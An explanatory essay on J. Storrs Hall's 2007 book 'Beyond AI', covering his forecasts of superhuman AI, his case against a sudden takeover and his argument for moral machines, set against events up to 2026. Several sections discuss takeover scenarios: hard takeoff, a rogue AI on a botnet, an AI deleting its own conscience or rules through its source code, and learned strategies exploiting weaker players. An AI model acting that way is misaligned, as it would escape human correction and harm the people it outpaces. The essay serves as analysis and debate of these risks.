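# J. Storrs Hall's "Beyond AI" (2007): its forecast of machine intelligence and its case for moral machines

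## What is "Beyond AI", and how did the singularity movement receive it?

*Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* is a popular book about artificial intelligence by the American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, published by Prometheus Books in May 2007. Hall forecasts gradual progress from the programs of that time to machines far more capable than people, and he holds that such machines stand a good chance of becoming more ethical than their makers. The second claim was unusual. Many writers in 2007 expected machines to overtake us, but those who had thought longest about the dangers tended to think the machines' values were what was most likely to go wrong.

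Hall was better known at the time for nanotechnology. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Dr. J. Storrs "Josh" Hall*, he originated utility fog, an imagined swarm of microscopic robots that would link arms to form a chair or a wall on demand, and he founded the internet discussion group sci.nanotech and moderated it for a decade. But his training was in computing, and he had a doctorate from Rutgers University, where he also worked as a researcher. When the book came out, he was a research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nanotechnology research group, and chief scientist of Nanorex, a company that made software for designing molecular machines. In February 2009 the Foresight Institute, a think tank that had promoted nanotechnology since 1986, made him its president. Its founder, Christine Peterson, said in *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints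 Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) that his expertise would let the institute cover a wider range of technologies. The book grew out of his earlier essay "Ethics for Machines".

### The Singularity and its institute

The natural audience for all this was the movement around the Singularity, the idea that AI will speed up its own improvement until people can no longer follow or steer the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted believers into schools by how they arrived at the idea, in a talk that Ronald Bailey (2007) summarized for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The "Event Horizon" school follows the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who found in the 1970s that he could not write about a future containing minds greater than ours. He compared that future to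 a black hole, whose horizon no outside observer can see past. The "Accelerationists" extrapolate from the exponential growth of information technology. The "Intelligence Explosion" school goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that technology comes from intelligence, so once intelligence uses technology to improve intelligence, each gain helps produce the next, leading to superintelligence. Yudkowsky noted that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

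Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), was the best-known Accelerationist and the movement's great optimist. He expected people to merge so thoroughly with their computers that they would become the superintelligences themselves, so no machine would take over the world.

The Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the movement's more worried groups. *Asterisk*'s *More Was Possible* retells the story that its circle worked out in mailing lists, papers and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In this story, an AI that can rewrite itself improves extremely fast, and the values its programmers tried to give it warp beyond recognition, leaving it with goals alien to ours. Even if it doesn't hate people, keeping them alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve those goals, and it could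 use their atoms for something else. Extinction is therefore the default result. In *Asterisk*'s retelling the only hope is not to build such an AI, but in 2007 the Institute had a more constructive aim. Bailey reported that it wanted to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans, and that its members hoped to create a friendly one first.

Hall agreed with the Institute that machines would surpass humans and that nobody should leave the machines' morals to chance. But he disagreed about the hard takeoff, in which one AI rapidly improves itself and suddenly goes from roughly human ability to dominance. He thought this was very unlikely.

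### How the book is built

The book has twenty-one chapters, including the introduction, and opens with a letter to a future AI. Anthony Berglas, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2014 while writing his own on the subject, describes the letter as a plea. Hall asks the machine to keep the conscience that people have given it, at least until its intelligence has matured into wisdom, when it will surely develop a better one. In this view, humans are only barely intelligent and barely moral, so the conscience they can give a machine is imperfect.

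The early chapters tell the history of AI, which Hall traces to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the early 1940s, the US Army asked Wiener for a better anti-aircraft gun, as the existing ones were prone to strange oscillations. Wiener learned from Arturo Rosenblueth, a colleague at Harvard Medical School, that patients with a neurological illness called purpose tremor had similar spasms. The two men concluded that guns and bodies steer themselves by similar mechanisms of prediction and feedback. Their comparison led to cybernetics, the study of such control systems, from which Hall says AI developed.

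A long middle section discusses how to design a mind. Hall blames much of AI's early failure on "formalist float", which Berglas explains as the gap between a naive symbolic description of a problem and the much deeper, partly non-symbolic representation needed to solve it. In Hall's view, existing programs could not handle new kinds of problems. He calls a system that can do so "autogenous", meaning that it extends its own abilities by learning, without people reprogramming it. He admits that his ideas for designing one are tentative. The basic unit, called a SIGMA, combines a memory of past experiences with a controller that uses the memory to reach a goal in the current situation. A low-level SIGMA might move a robot arm. Higher ones work only through those below them, up to a kind of little man at the top who runs the whole system. Hall also describes the mind as a market in which agents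 bid for tasks and the one offering the best value gets the work.

The next chapters, "Kinds of Minds" and "When," present a scale of machine abilities and discuss dates. The last five chapters are philosophical and mostly about ethics.

Hall argues two main theses in *Beyond AI*. The first is that machine intelligence will arrive gradually, across many systems, and will continue past the human level. The second is that machines that start out with a conscience can be expected to become morally better still, because he thinks people have become better by growing smarter. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the chapter that makes the moral argument, Hall foresees machines that are more honest than people and free of our animal heritage, and that would serve us as friends and guides if we earn their company.

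### The talk in San Francisco

Hall presented his case for moral machines to the movement in person at the second Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* (Lamis, 2007) noted that it followed one at Stanford the year before. Bailey put the audience at about 600. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who spoke there and sat on the Institute's advisory board, put it at about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets represented. Both figures are round numbers from people who attended, and there is no evidence to show which is more accurate.

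Most of the AI builders Bailey heard had given up on the idea that programmers could specify every detail of a mind, and many had concluded that the best way to get an AI was to raise one. Sam Adams of IBM described Joshua Blue, a project that aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old. Ben Goertzel, of the AI company Novamente, wanted to release AI babies and pets into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human players would teach them. These views suited Hall, whose talk on Sunday morning applied much the same idea to morals.

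He built it around the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Hall noted that Asimov's whole point was that the laws are inadequate, though people often take them for a serious proposal.

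Hall had reasons of his own for dropping them, which Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) set down the same day. Asimov imagined the laws hardwired into a robot's circuits, whereas real AIs will be largely software. Asimov's robots also never improved themselves, and Hall hoped that ours would. An AI with access to its own source code could strike out a fixed rule whenever it liked. (It could presumably strike out a conscience too, so Hall needs some further reason why a machine would choose to keep one. The talk, as the two reports give it, did not supply that reason.)

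The objection that people remembered was that nobody can write a rule for an environment that nobody can predict. Hall's illustration was Hammurabi, the Babylonian king of the eighteenth century BC, trying to write a law that would cover Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts through accounting fraud. Bailey checked and found that the Code of Hammurabi does deal with commercial fraud. It requires a herdsman who makes false returns of the natural increase of his flock to pay the owner ten times the loss. This weakens Hall's illustration but probably helps his argument. The Babylonian rule covers Enron only if somebody recognizes that a web of shell partnerships is the same sort of thing as a miscounted flock, and the Code doesn't explain how to recognize that.

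Hall uses "conscience" to mean built-in moral machinery together with a learned ethic, as opposed to a fixed list of rules. A conscience lets its owner apply a moral idea in circumstances that the teacher never met. Hall told the audience that people have long been installing consciences by raising children.

Yudkowsky made a related point at the same meeting. He asked the audience to imagine the values that the ancient Greeks might have built into their AIs. Bailey concluded that such machines would surely have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Hall and Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading thinker, thus largely agreed that it would be foolish to fix one era's morals in a machine. They differed on how much to trust what the machine would later become.

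Hall did offer laws of his own, though they read more like a syllabus than a legal code:

- A robot shall understand as much as possible. Hall cited Socrates, for whom knowledge was the only good and ignorance the only evil. In particular the robot should understand what the blog's notes spell "mimetic" evolution and connect with Aristotle's theory of imitation. Hall almost certainly said "memetic", meaning the way ideas spread and compete within a culture, since he added that evolution is where morals come from.
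- A robot shall be open source, so that outsiders can inspect its motives and capabilities.
- A robot shall be "economically sentient", which is to say that it should grasp how economies work and let that guide its decisions.
- A robot shall keep the Boy Scout Law (trustworthy, loyal, helpful and so on) and do a good turn daily.

He had a rule of thumb as well: "Ideas should compete; bodies should cooperate."

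Hall argued for open-source AI with an analogy he credited to his friend Robin Hanson, an economist. In this analogy, modern corporations are superhuman psychopaths, with more power than any person and no conscience, yet people mostly manage to live alongside them. Hall attributed this partly to audits. He said money serves as a corporation's emotion, so a law that makes the company open its books to outsiders exposes its motives. Governments are similar, and in Bailey's account the less transparent ones are more likely to commit atrocities. By this reasoning, an AI should earn trust if anyone can read its source code.

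It is debatable how reassuring this is. Bailey himself observed that governments caused most of the twentieth century's 262 million violent deaths, and did so with fairly crude technology. The survival of the species is a weak standard of safety. Corporations and governments also consist of people, many of whom have consciences and sometimes refuse an order or call a reporter. Hall predicted in the same talk that by 2050 management information systems will run most corporations, and that their first law will be to make a profit. Such a company would lack the people who now restrain it, so auditors would have more to do than they have today. Auditing also works because accountants can read the accounts, and the analogy assumes that the inner workings of a mind will be readable too.

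### What people made of it

The book's endorsements were warm. Kurzweil called it a must-read and highlighted Hall's optimism about both the capability and the impact of AI. Eric S. Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software, found it "an entertaining and very thought-provoking ramble through the wilds of AI". Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology and on the legal rights of robots, responded to the claim that machines may develop superior moral instincts with "I'm almost convinced", a notable reservation in a line printed to sell the book.

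Independent reviewers liked the writing more consistently than the conclusions. In *The Artificial Mind and the Posthuman Future* (2007), a review for *The Futurist*, Patrick Tucker found the book wonderfully written and its case that human-level AI is coming convincing. But he thought its reassurances repeated what techno-enthusiasts had been saying for years. Hall had compared the most advanced AI to the 800-pound gorilla of the old joke, which sits anywhere it wants, and Tucker summarized the moral argument as "trust the gorilla. What choice do you have?"

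Peter McCluskey (2007), in a review also titled *Beyond AI*, reached nearly the opposite judgement about which part of the book was valuable. McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI and economics, thought the first two thirds, on the state of AI and its likely takeoff, were better than competing books only in being easier to read. He called the last five chapters "surprisingly good" and thought they should shame most professional philosophers. He particularly praised the treatment of consciousness and the use of game theory and evolution to frame ethics. He also thought that the arguments for optimism were weaker than Hall supposed and that Hall's dismissal of a runaway AI was thoughtless.

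The book received modest attention outside these circles. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford (2008) reviewed it for *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, and the sociologist Arthur Shostak (2009) wrote two pages about it in a humanities journal. On Goodreads, it has 90 ratings, 54 of them four or five stars, and nine written reviews.

The Singularity Institute gave Hall a platform, but its members do not seem to have published a full reply to his book. The nearest thing is an exchange among readers of the rationalist blog LessWrong, in the comments on *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, a March 2009 post in which Carl Shulman warned against treating Yudkowsky as the source of every idea he passed on. One commenter, who had just finished the book, was very interested in how it overlapped with Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and how it differed, partly because the differences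 resembled Hanson's criticisms. (Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued at length in late 2008 over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly.) Another was disappointed that the book added so little to Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

The harshest verdict in the thread came from a participant writing to Yudkowsky. This reader thought Hall gives a passable history of AI and relays standard ideas from philosophy and social science well enough, but makes "glaring errors" as soon as he offers original ideas about how powerful intelligences would behave. The comment does not list the errors. Yudkowsky apparently wrote one of the replies, which refers to "my own work" and "my readers". He answered only that he saw more difference between his work and other people's than his readers did.

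## How and when did Hall expect machines to pass us, and what has happened since?

Hall used Greek prefixes to name levels of machine intelligence relative to ours. A hypohuman AI is below the human range. A diahuman AI is within it, and because that range is broad, Hall treated crossing it as a phase. An epihuman AI is just above the range, comparable to about a thousand very bright people working together. A hyperhuman AI is comparable to a thousand epihuman ones tightly integrated, or to the whole human race. Two other terms, parahuman and allohuman, use the prefixes for "alongside" and "other" to describe how similar a mind is to ours, regardless of its ability.

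A thousand times a thousand is a million bright people, which seems few to stand in for all of humanity. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), a journal paper based on the book's seventh chapter, Hall notes that roughly one percent of people become scientists or engineers. If that share held worldwide, there would have been more than sixty million of them in 2007. A million bright people could stand in for humanity only if tight integration made them much more capable.

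A scale like this also treats ability as one quantity. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, a talk that answers Hall point by point, Tim Tyler doubts that "human-level" intelligence exists. Machines have been overtaking people one field at a time for decades, in areas such as chess and factoring large numbers.

### Speed, hardware and dates

Moore's law is the trend for computing power per dollar to grow exponentially. Hall inferred from it that a program that thinks as well and as fast as a person would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later on machinery of the same cost, even if the program itself never improved. He gave four illustrations, and multiplying the time in each by 1,000 gives the human time he must have had in mind.

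| Task | Time for the machine | Human time implied |
|---|---|---|
| Read an average book with full comprehension | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Take a college course, with homework and research | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Write a book, with research | 2 to 3 hours | 2,000 to 3,000 hours |
| Produce a lifetime's intellectual output | a couple of weeks | about 38 years |

The last three are sensible. A 167-hour course works out to about eleven hours a week over a fifteen-week term, and 2,000 hours is a working year. But nobody reads an average book in 17 minutes. At 250 words a minute, an 80,000-word book takes more than five hours, so the machine would need about twenty seconds.

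The factor of 1,000 is itself optimistic, because it requires computing power per dollar to double every year for ten years. If doubling takes eighteen months, the factor is about 100, and if it takes two years, only 32. Better algorithms can't make up the difference, because Hall's example assumes the same software throughout. Otherwise, his belief that better algorithms speed programs up about as much as better chips do would raise the factor of 32 to about 1,000 (32 × 32).

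Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is faster than Hall's rate, but some of the growth comes from buyers spending more, whereas Hall's example concerns how much computing power a fixed sum will buy.

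The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human-equivalent mind needs about 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations a second. Kurzweil's estimate was a thousand times higher. Hall thought 10 teraops might be enough to run a human equivalent in real time once programmers completely understood and optimized the software (his journal paper gives 10 to 100), but that early versions would need much more. By his best estimate, only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a diahuman AI in 2007, and their owners had not spent millions of dollars on them for AI experiments.

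A good gaming graphics card now exceeds 10 teraops, so if the low estimate was right, hardware for running a mind has become cheap. But Hall's figures are for running a finished mind and leave out the computation needed to train one, which involves adjusting a program's internal settings over huge quantities of data. AI companies now build on a far larger scale than the supercomputers Hall discussed. Colossus 2, the biggest AI data center in operation in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

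Hall's dates were earlier than Kurzweil's. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), a short piece for *The Futurist*, he wrote that the breakthroughs needed for expert programs to learn for themselves could easily come in the next decade. Kurzweil's date was one or two decades later. Hall also recalled in the piece that he had reviewed one of Kurzweil's earlier books, and that Kurzweil told him he was the only reviewer to call it too conservative. In *Beyond AI*, Hall thought it almost certain that someone would build a superhuman AI without a conscience, probably within two decades. He also expected a full decade to pass between the first general, autogenous AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people.

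Hall's dates come from remarks in different places, but they fit together fairly well. He expected machines that learn for themselves by about 2016, and machines that surpass us ten years later, in 2026 or 2027. In 2011 he went further and predicted that AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade, but this had not happened by 2021.

### Can a mind improve itself without limit?

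Hall tried to distinguish faster thinking from better thinking. For self-improvement, the question was whether any learning machine could keep improving itself indefinitely. He called this capacity universality, by analogy with the universal computer, which can carry out any computation that another computer can.

Many researchers thought the idea of such a machine was a mistake, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. Fifty years of experience supported them. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but both stopped making progress. Roman Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), illustrates the pattern with a program that makes other programs faster. If you apply it to its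 own code, it may gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

The sceptics also argued from theory that a machine that learns quickly must start with assumptions about what it is likely to find, and that those assumptions keep it from finding other things. Living minds aren't obvious counterexamples to the sceptics' view, since chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI and no individual human goes into runaway self-improvement.

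Hall had several replies, of uneven strength:

- Cells copy themselves and no factory does, so the lack of an engineered example proves little.
- Evolution searches and builds much as AM did, and by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.
- Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, can discover any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out in full, but Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations, and so no fixed ceiling on learning.
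- Neanderthals had brains 10 percent bigger than ours and kept essentially the same technology for 100,000 years. *Homo sapiens* spread over the whole planet, a difference so large that Hall thought it needed a difference in kind to explain it.

Hall was most persuaded by an argument about science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get attached to ideas, but the scientific community replaces its members and eventually its assumptions, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it might learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so universality requires nothing beyond the human level. He concluded that the hypothesis "is true". That seems too quick, because science could still reach a ceiling after a few centuries of exponential growth.

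Hall suggested that the average person may fall just short of universality. He put the IQ of a research scientist at about 140 and wondered whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. Even the smarter AI might become set in its ways. Science often advances because a maverick rejects what everyone else believes, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift. A community can try many sets of assumptions until one fits the world, whereas a lone genius may spend eternity on the wrong one. Hall therefore thought that it would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists before self-improvement could feed on itself without limit.

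### The case against a sudden takeover

A hard takeoff could happen in two ways. One AI might improve itself very rapidly, or a group might develop one slowly in secret and then suddenly reveal it, as in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Hall replied to both that in 2007 even a supercomputer devoted entirely to AI would have run only about one ordinary human mind.

His second argument was that automatic programming was among the most backward parts of AI. He therefore expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers", whereas people who fear a hard takeoff assume that an early superintelligence would write better software for the next one. The first AI computer scientist would add just one more scientist to a field already working to improve AI. Hall expected AIs' own work to speed up progress noticeably only once their total effort began to rival that of human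 researchers. A visible breakthrough would probably speed it up sooner by attracting funding and talent.

Third, minds take time to mature. People need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in anything. Even if someone had a complete theory of mind, turning it into software would take years, and the early versions would be full of bugs.

Hall added an economic argument in a 2008 paper, "Engineering Utopia". As Tyler reports it, an AI has to earn its living and can spare only a small part of its resources for improving itself. If it isn't a hardware expert, it will do better buying chips from Intel than designing its own. Yampolskiy cites the same paper for a "Catch 22", in which an AI would already need hyperhuman ability to start improving itself.

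Tyler shares Hall's doubts about a sudden takeoff but finds many of his reasons unconvincing. A small share of a very large income still pays for a lot of research. A human expert may take thirty years to produce, but a machine expert needs to mature only once before its owners can copy it, so one AI scientist could become thousands. This seriously weakens Hall's "one more scientist" argument, though perhaps less so his theory of universality. Hall valued a community because its members were wrong in different ways, but a thousand copies of one researcher have the same blind spots, so developers would have to make the copies differ.

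Hall allowed two exceptions, which he called wild cards. The first was a rogue AI running on a botnet, a network of hijacked PCs. He estimated the whole internet's processing power at 10,000 human equivalents by Moravec's measure or 10 by Kurzweil's, and he doubted that any botnet could collect even a fraction of one percent of it. One percent would equal 100 human minds by Moravec's measure but only a tenth of one by Kurzweil's. Hall thought the lower figure was more realistic because hijacked PCs are scattered and slow to communicate. The AI would also have to keep fighting for its computers. He expected botnet AIs to appear eventually, but he didn't expect them to be the first AIs.

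The other wild card was that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, might be right that a mind needs very little computing power. Hall's analogy was that birds are immensely complicated, but an airplane flies with far fewer moving parts. By Minsky's estimate, almost any business or university computing center already had enough power for a mind, so a researcher who found a simple, universal learning algorithm could set off a runaway process with existing equipment. Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to right than most of the field believed, but thought adaptable minds would still need a great deal of computationally intensive search.

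McCluskey, the investor who admired the book's chapters on ethics, thought Hall had refuted the wrong scenario. He agreed that an AI was unlikely to take off as fast as some people imagined, but argued that if AIs improve at different rates for long enough, one can end up far ahead of the others without any sudden jump. Hall recognized that large disparities could undermine cooperation between machines, but he called the idea of a single AI winning hegemony over the world by its own efforts "ludicrous". McCluskey's counterexample was the Neanderthals, who had little chance to adapt while humans accumulated knowledge.

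Hall's own paper, *Self-improving AI*, strengthens that example against him. It says modern humans arrived in Europe about 46,000 years ago and the Neanderthals were gone within 6,000 years, even though that was an extremely soft takeoff. McCluskey did not claim to know whether trading with humans would have saved the Neanderthals, but the objection seems right, because ruling out an overnight takeover does not rule out a slow one.

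### The forecasts against the record

Hall got the order of the jobs wrong. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a rate of nearly 50,000 lines a day. Hall had expected this kind of machine to resemble a slow, inexperienced human.

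Progress in driving has been more uneven. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the company's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California had just barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

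The order matters because Hall was counting on the first capable AIs to do jobs like answering telephones and driving trucks. People would then have years of experience with them before any AI worked on AI. Programming is much closer to AI research than either job, so people have not had those years.

Hall did better on what would happen next. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (*Decrypt*, October 2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. This is very close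 to Hall's prediction that money would make a difference before machine researchers did.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview reported by *The News International* in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing a large share of the work while the work gets harder, leaving the overall rate about the same. Alternatively, the situation may have changed over the autumn.

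Yampolskiy distinguished direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from the indirect kind, in which improvement comes from a collaboration, for instance between AI programs and human scientists. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the direct kind. DeepMind's October figures describe a collaboration, with AI doing much of the writing and people still involved in most changes. Hall's threshold for a real acceleration was an AI effort that rivals the human one, and the figures suggest that DeepMind had not clearly crossed it.

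The forecast of a full decade between general AI and something well above us is harder to check, because nobody can say for certain when to start counting. Current models learn an enormous amount in training, but people still organize most of that training, so the models are only partly autogenous. McCluskey foresaw the difficulty of knowing when to start in 2007. He noted that H. G. Wells predicted in 1907 that someone would build a flying machine, unaware that the Wright brothers had done so in 1903. McCluskey wondered whether anyone would notice an AI with the knowledge of a four-year-old and the ability to keep learning, or whether reports about it would sound just like the reports about all the failed AIs.

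### What Hall has said since

Hall thinks the boom has vindicated him. In Eric Jorgenson's *The Next Industrial Revolution w/ J. Storrs Hall*, a podcast interview from after the reissue of his later book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he recalled predicting that people would keep working on AI until it noticeably worked, and that investors would then pour in money and the process would accelerate itself. His example of the turning point was Google Translate, which improved overnight when Google switched it to a neural network. The prediction is in *Beyond AI*, and it was a good one, though he dated it to "10 years ago" when the book was already well over a decade old.

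Hall's explanation of the progress has shifted. In 2007 he wrote that the hardware for a human-level mind existed but the software did not. In *Why Doesn't Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?*, a WhoWhatWhy interview given after large language models had become prominent, he credited enormous amounts of computing power. He said researchers had not come close to fully understanding intelligence but had found techniques that "just work". This is roughly the compromise he had proposed between Minsky's view and his own, a learning method simpler than the brain that still uses a great deal of computation.

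Hall told Jorgenson that *Beyond AI* was the first book in what people now call AI safety and that nobody read it for ten years. The Singularity Institute's circle was already writing about the danger online when the book came out. When Jorgenson asked whether general AI worried him now, Hall said, "I don't think so." He said AI was like any other powerful technology and could be very dangerous if somebody set out to do harm with it. His warning in the book was stronger, because there he also saw danger from researchers who had no bad intentions but were so busy getting the machine to think that they didn't give it a conscience.

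## Why did Hall expect machines to be more ethical than people?

The book's moral argument began as a theory of what morality is for. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, compared moral codes to grammars. Most people absorb both without studying them, so he inferred that we have a moral instinct like the one for language, with brain structures that prepare us to learn a moral code and limit which codes we can learn. The codes vary and compete. When a group's rules help it grow, trade or win wars, the group spreads those rules and its neighbors imitate it.

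On this theory, a moral code exists to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. In many situations each person does best by cheating, though everyone would be better off if nobody cheated. Before science, people also couldn't foresee many of the long-term effects of their actions. A rule that overrode self-interest and common sense could therefore help a group even if no member understood why. Hall thought the codes were in this sense smarter than the people who followed them. He warned that people who tinker with their morals usually start by adjusting them to suit themselves.

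Hall concluded that special orders to protect humans would be useless, since a machine smarter than its programmers could get around them as easily as around Asimov's laws. Such a machine would need an ethics as valuable to it as ours is to us. He also thought we had a duty to build machines morally better than ourselves, because they would take better care of everything we value. He supported this with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which you choose a society without knowing who in it you will be. Hall argued that you would choose to add wise robots to the human world, since you might be one of them, and if not, they would make your life better. But this assumes that the robots are benevolent, which is the point in dispute.

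Eric Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, strongly recommended Hall's essay. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Peter Voss objected that Hall confused description with prescription and never justified his implied goal of "group dynamism". I think the objection is essentially correct.

 

Hall judged that having corporations is probably moral because societies that have them are more dynamic. He also counted military power as one sign of a successful moral code, so an empire that enslaved its neighbors could score well by that measure.

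Voss also complained that Hall condemned self-interest and neglected the importance of intelligence. Voss (2006) expected AI to make people more moral by helping them think through the consequences of their choices. Hall had moved much closer to this view by the time he wrote the book, where he credits most of our moral progress to our having become smarter. He thought a machine would have less need for rules that override common sense, because it would see further ahead. This reasoning works for rules that serve your own long-term interest, such as not cheating a regular customer. But seeing further ahead won't make a rule more appealing to you if it benefits the group at your expense.

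### When cheating stops paying

Hall's main evidence that self-interest can lead to decent behavior was a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, a player does better by cheating, whatever the other player does.

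Repetition changes this. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the game against each other many times. The first had 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Points in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3... |
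| Always cheat | 5, 1, 1, 1... |
| Alternate, starting with a cheat | 5, 0, 5, 0... |

Let *w* be the chance that the players meet for another round. Constant cheating gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so constant cheating has no advantage once *w* reaches 1/2. Alternating between cheating and cooperating is harder to deter. It scores 5 and then 0 over each pair of rounds, while a cooperator would score 3 and then, with probability *w*, another 3. Cooperation does at least as well only if 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, so if neither kind of cheating beats cooperation against it, no other strategy does.

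A 2/3 chance of meeting the same partner again and recognizing it means an average of only three rounds, and AIs could easily exceed that. Hall pointed out that an AI has no fixed lifespan, so it could expect to live with the consequences of its actions and would have to hide a misdeed forever. But a long life doesn't help if an AI deals with a million strangers once each, or if a cheat can copy itself under a new name. Hall therefore also relied on AIs being able to track far more individuals than people can, and in much greater detail.

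Universal cheating is stable too, because a lone cooperator among cheats loses the first round of every match. To succeed, cooperators have to meet each other. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points from a match, two cheats expect 10, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a cheat expects 9. Tit-for-tat players therefore outscore the cheats around them once about one in twenty of their matches is with each other. Hall called such groups "mutual admiration societies". In a December 2006 lecture, he described a "moral ladder", on which the strategy that succeeds in a given population is often slightly nicer than the average, so the population becomes nicer step by step. An AI that understood this would not have to learn it from painful experience.

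The tournaments support the ladder only under some conditions. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, but the field suited it, since many entrants knew how well it had done in the first tournament and wrote programs that cooperated with it. When the researchers gave each move a 1 percent chance of being reversed, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than the average.

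They also ran a contest without such errors among 272 strategies. The winner was nicer than average, as Hall would have predicted, but researchers had trained most of the top strategies with machine learning. These cooperated with other strong players and appeared to exploit weak ones. This is a problem for Hall's argument, because he expected people to be the weak players.

### Promises that others can check

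Hall thought that machines could solve a problem people have with promises, which he illustrated with Newcomb's Problem. A being that predicts your choices almost perfectly offers you a glass box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You can take both or only the closed one. The being has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. By the time you choose, the money is either there or not, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. But people who reason this way find the closed box empty. To win the million, you have to be someone who will reliably refuse the extra $1,000, and the predictor has to be able to tell that you are.

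Many deals work the same way, because others will cooperate with you only if they can tell that you won't cheat later. Hall thought evolution had given us strong emotions to make such commitments believable. Revenge often hurts the avenger more than it helps, but a thief who knows that you will pursue him no matter what will probably rob somebody else. The open source code Hall called for at the Summit could provide a better guarantee, even if machines published only the part that determines their goals. It might also reduce the harm that errors do to tit-for-tat, since a partner could check whether a bad move was deliberate.

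Hall thought that machine rage would guarantee nothing, because a self-improving machine can rewrite itself. For the same reason, published code is a guarantee only if outsiders can confirm that the machine is running it and can check again after each upgrade.

### Free of our animal heritage

The most ambitious of Hall's other reasons for optimism was that intelligence itself favors honesty. He noted that criminality is associated with low IQ and that most career criminals are poor. He also cited a 2006 World Bank survey that put total wealth per person at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About 80 percent of the rich countries' wealth was intangible, and roughly half of that came from institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concluded that cheating benefits the cheater only in the short term and that smarter creatures are more likely to realize this.

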